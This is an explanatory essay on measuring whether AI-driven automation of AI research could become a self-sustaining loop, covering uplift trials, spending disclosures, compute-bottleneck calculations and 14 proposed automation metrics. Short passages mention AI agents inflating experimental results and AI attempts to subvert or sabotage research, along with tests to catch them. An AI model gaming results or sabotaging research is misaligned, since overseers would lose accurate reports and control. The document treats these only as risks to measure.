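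Researchers disagree even about whether AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said such AI already existed, and 35% thought it was between 3 and 25 years away. The poll is small, and its definition of recursive self-improvement required only that people play a reduced role, which respondents could interpret in very different ways.

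Expert judgement is most useful here for identifying what the answer depends on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest "blank spots" in his forecast. He doesn't think anyone knows how progress behaves when there is far more research talent than compute, and he thinks self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical".

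## Measurements that would tell a strong loop from a weak one

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how much more research they get done when their AI becomes slightly more capable. This response of research effort to AI capability is b in the condition r × b × c > 1. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating the whole product and tracking it over time is arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether acceleration will become self-sustaining.

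### What uplift studies leave out

Most uplift studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but estimating b requires comparing a model with a slightly worse one. Suppose a study finds that engineers are twice as productive with the latest model as with no AI. If the previous model, one ECI point lower, made them 1.95 times as productive, the new one added less than 3%. If the previous model made them only 1.6 times as productive, the new one added 25%. A self-sustaining loop needs about 15% per point when r is 1, so the loop would be much too weak in the first case and easily strong enough in the second, even though the measured uplift is twofold in both.

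Repeating a survey with each new model gives a rough trend, but people also change their tools and tasks between surveys. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomized trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A company could randomly assign one of two models to each research team and compare the teams' progress. The two models must differ enough for the trial to detect the effect. For models one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, had a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. For models four points apart, the gains would be 41% and 75%, which a trial of that size might distinguish.

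### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could also release data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide spending among research inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to research.

To calculate efficiency growth, outsiders mainly need the training compute of models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for separate spending figures for staff, data, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI for research. They want the staff figures split by seniority and between researchers and engineers.

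The share spent on running AI matters most for b. Suppose in one year a company's efficiency grows fivefold, its research staff doubles, its experimental compute triples, and the computing power used to run its AI researchers grows 30-fold. The next table compares two possible shares for AI, with the rest of the budget split equally between people and experiments. It uses 0.3 for γ, the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them, and 6.5 for c.

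| AI's share of research spending | Growth in total research effort | r | b | r × b × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8-fold | 1.58 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 6.7-fold | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

With the higher share, r is lower because the company needed more effort for the same progress. But the loop is more than four times as strong, because better AI improves a much larger part of the research. An outsider who didn't know the spending share could mistake one company for the other.

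Total research spending, adjusted for price changes, would help check the growth in effort. If spending quadruples while average input prices fall by 20%, effort grows fivefold. No standard price index suits AI research, where computing prices fall quickly but wages don't, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to construct their own.

They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar measure: the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. The report describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

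Such a count should weight each advance by its size. If AI finds 80 improvements of 0.1% each and people find 20 improvements of 2% each, AI has found 80% of the improvements but supplied only about 17% of the total logarithmic gain.

### Experiments with data and chips

Published figures would still cover a period when staff, chips and AI all grew together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress, because researchers can change one input at a time.

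Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in all four combinations. If new data accounts for most of the improvement, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely. That result would be weaker evidence against a strong loop if AI could produce the better data itself.

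They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful improvements each finds. A related experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If so, a shortage of chips would hold research back less.

They estimate that compute has a weight of about two thirds in research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, only the remaining third responds to additional AI researchers, so an r of 1.5 has the same effect as an r of 0.5 would have without the bottleneck. They calculate that this correction brings all their central estimates of r below 1.

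The main practical difficulty is cost, because testing a method at the scale of the leading AI models requires enough chips to train one, and few organisations outside the largest companies have that many. Ho and Whitfill also warn that researchers could still interpret good experiments with a flawed model.

### Why doubling isn't enough

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomized amounts of both. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of human labour could cut the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

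Managers' answers about doubling would have to be very accurate to settle the matter. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour increases, using the standard formula with equal weight on labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
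| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | no limit |

After a doubling in the number of researchers, the highest and lowest figures differ by only 10%. A manager's guess isn't that precise, so a survey should also ask about 10 or 100 times as many researchers, although managers have no experience of such increases.

The row for 0.83 matches an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Even with that limit, progress could accelerate dramatically before the limit took effect. The post quotes Epoch AI saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and research ideas depend on each other.

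### A protocol with AI researchers

AI labour is useful here because it is cheap and a company can increase it 100-fold, which it can't do with people. For example, a company might use it in the following design.

The company chooses 80 separate research problems, such as reducing the compute needed to train various small models to a fixed accuracy. It randomly assigns 20 problems to each of four groups. All groups use the same AI model and have two weeks. The computing power that runs the agents counts as labour, and each group has a separate budget for experiments.

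The outcome is the average rate at which each group improves efficiency. To prevent agents from inflating their results, the company measures accuracy on data the agents haven't seen and repeats each successful method on a model ten times as large.

The last two columns give the speeds that the formula predicts if λ, the elasticity of improvements with respect to total effort, is 0.5.

| Agents per problem | Experimental compute | Speed if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | Speed if it is 2 |
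|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The company then multiplies the gain from extra agents alone by the gain from extra compute alone. The two inputs are substitutes if the product is larger than the gain from increasing both, and complements if it is smaller. In the table, the product is about 2 for complements and 30 for substitutes, compared with a joint gain of 10. The company doesn't need to know λ or the weights of labour and compute to use this test, as long as the formula is roughly right.

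If the inputs are strong complements, a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would probably be weak. If they are substitutes, one major objection to an explosion would be much weaker, but an explosion would still require r × b × c to exceed 1. The company could estimate b by repeating the experiment with a better model. Repeating it on larger target models would show whether experiments need more compute as models grow, which Cunningham and colleagues say is unclear.

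The design's main weakness is that it covers only problems with a score. It could show that labour replaces chips well when agents tune training code, but that result might not hold for research on new architectures.

### Fourteen measures of automation

Companies can track some changes without running experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and assess how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. Eight of them bear most directly on the pace of research:

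| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | AI may not be the cause |
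| Staff estimates of productivity | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours don't measure output |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Individual performance is hard to measure |
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define activities differently |
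| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |

The other six concern how much companies rely on AI and supervise it. They cover AI's role in major decisions, the actions it may take without approval, defects in its work, real attempts to subvert research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and tests of whether a company's safeguards would catch sabotage.

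Some of the metrics could easily mislead. The number of researchers, for example, might not fall as their work is automated. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can make people more valuable until it can replace them completely, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. They recommend using several metrics together, because one can offset the weaknesses of another.

Some of the most useful figures are among those companies are most reluctant to share. A breakdown of compute use by activity would help show how much companies rely on AI researchers, but it would also reveal their resources and priorities to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

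Reporting is still voluntary and incomplete. Figures on AI's ideas are missing, and Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in October 2026, also found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates or the compute used for experiments that AI directs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many related figures, but an outsider can't combine them into an estimate of the loop's strength.

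*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that neither company has proposed values of these metrics at which it would limit automation. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration applies to the overall pace of progress, which is harder to measure than most of the individual metrics.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table lists what researchers should see if the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration and what they should see if it isn't.

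| Observation | Strong loop | Weak loop | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with a fixed stock of chips | Keeps speeding up over several generations | Slows, perhaps after an initial burst | Nobody, because companies keep adding chips |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Stays above the threshold, about 15% if r is 1 | Stays below it or exceeds it only briefly | Companies could measure it |
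| Generation time | Keeps getting shorter until it nears a minimum | Stops shrinking early or lengthens | Companies; release dates give outsiders a rough idea |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Improve soon after coding and mathematics, if the loop is broad | Improve slowly and need new data from people | Few good tests exist |
| Work that only people can do | Shrinks with each generation | Stays large because new tasks keep appearing | Companies |

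The closest thing to a direct test would be to measure how fast AI improves with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. But one such year wouldn't confirm a strong loop, because even if a compute bottleneck limited progress to 30 times its old pace, AI could produce a year like that before progress slowed.

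Effort per ECI point is easier to measure, but the threshold rises if r falls, so a company would have to keep estimating r and c alongside b.

Shorter gaps between public releases are weak evidence of a strong loop, because a company may release a model early to win customers or hold it back for its own research. The useful figure is the time from one internal model to the better one it helped build. Toner and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

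Hard-to-check tasks are mainly useful for distinguishing a narrow acceleration from a broad one. Toner and colleagues recommend testing for a broader acceleration by measuring whether AI needs less data to learn an unfamiliar task as AI research becomes more automated. If it does, gains in AI research are more likely to carry over to other fields.

### Why a clear signal might come late

Most evidence of automation appears only after companies have automated the work, and the last steps may be hard to see in the metrics. In Aghion and colleagues' model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, raising the automated share of research tasks from 98% to 99% raises the maximum research speed fourfold, from 2,500 to 10,000 times the original speed. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck could likewise greatly affect progress but barely change the metrics.

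Benchmarks can provide earlier warning, but they are weakest for the tasks where warning is most needed. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in levels, from engineering up through running experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. When they wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. AI might show little progress on strategy until shortly before it can do all AI research, so they suggest watching how quickly AI moves from each level to the next.

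Even good data may not persuade people who hold different assumptions. If AI is poor at operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress may see a lasting weakness, while those who expect fast progress may blame the software and predict a quick improvement. If AI automates many tasks, those who expect fast progress may predict that the rest will follow, while the others may reply that the remaining tasks are of a different kind. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Both sides could make the evidence more useful by stating beforehand which results would change their minds.

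Because companies control the evidence, a public signal could come even later. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation if it fears government intervention. Independent researchers can check a company's figures if they have the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, but the public may still see only the researchers' conclusions.

As generations get shorter, an observer has less time to act on the trend. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last. Waiting four generations to be sure of the pattern would take about 16 months, and the next generation would take less than two months.
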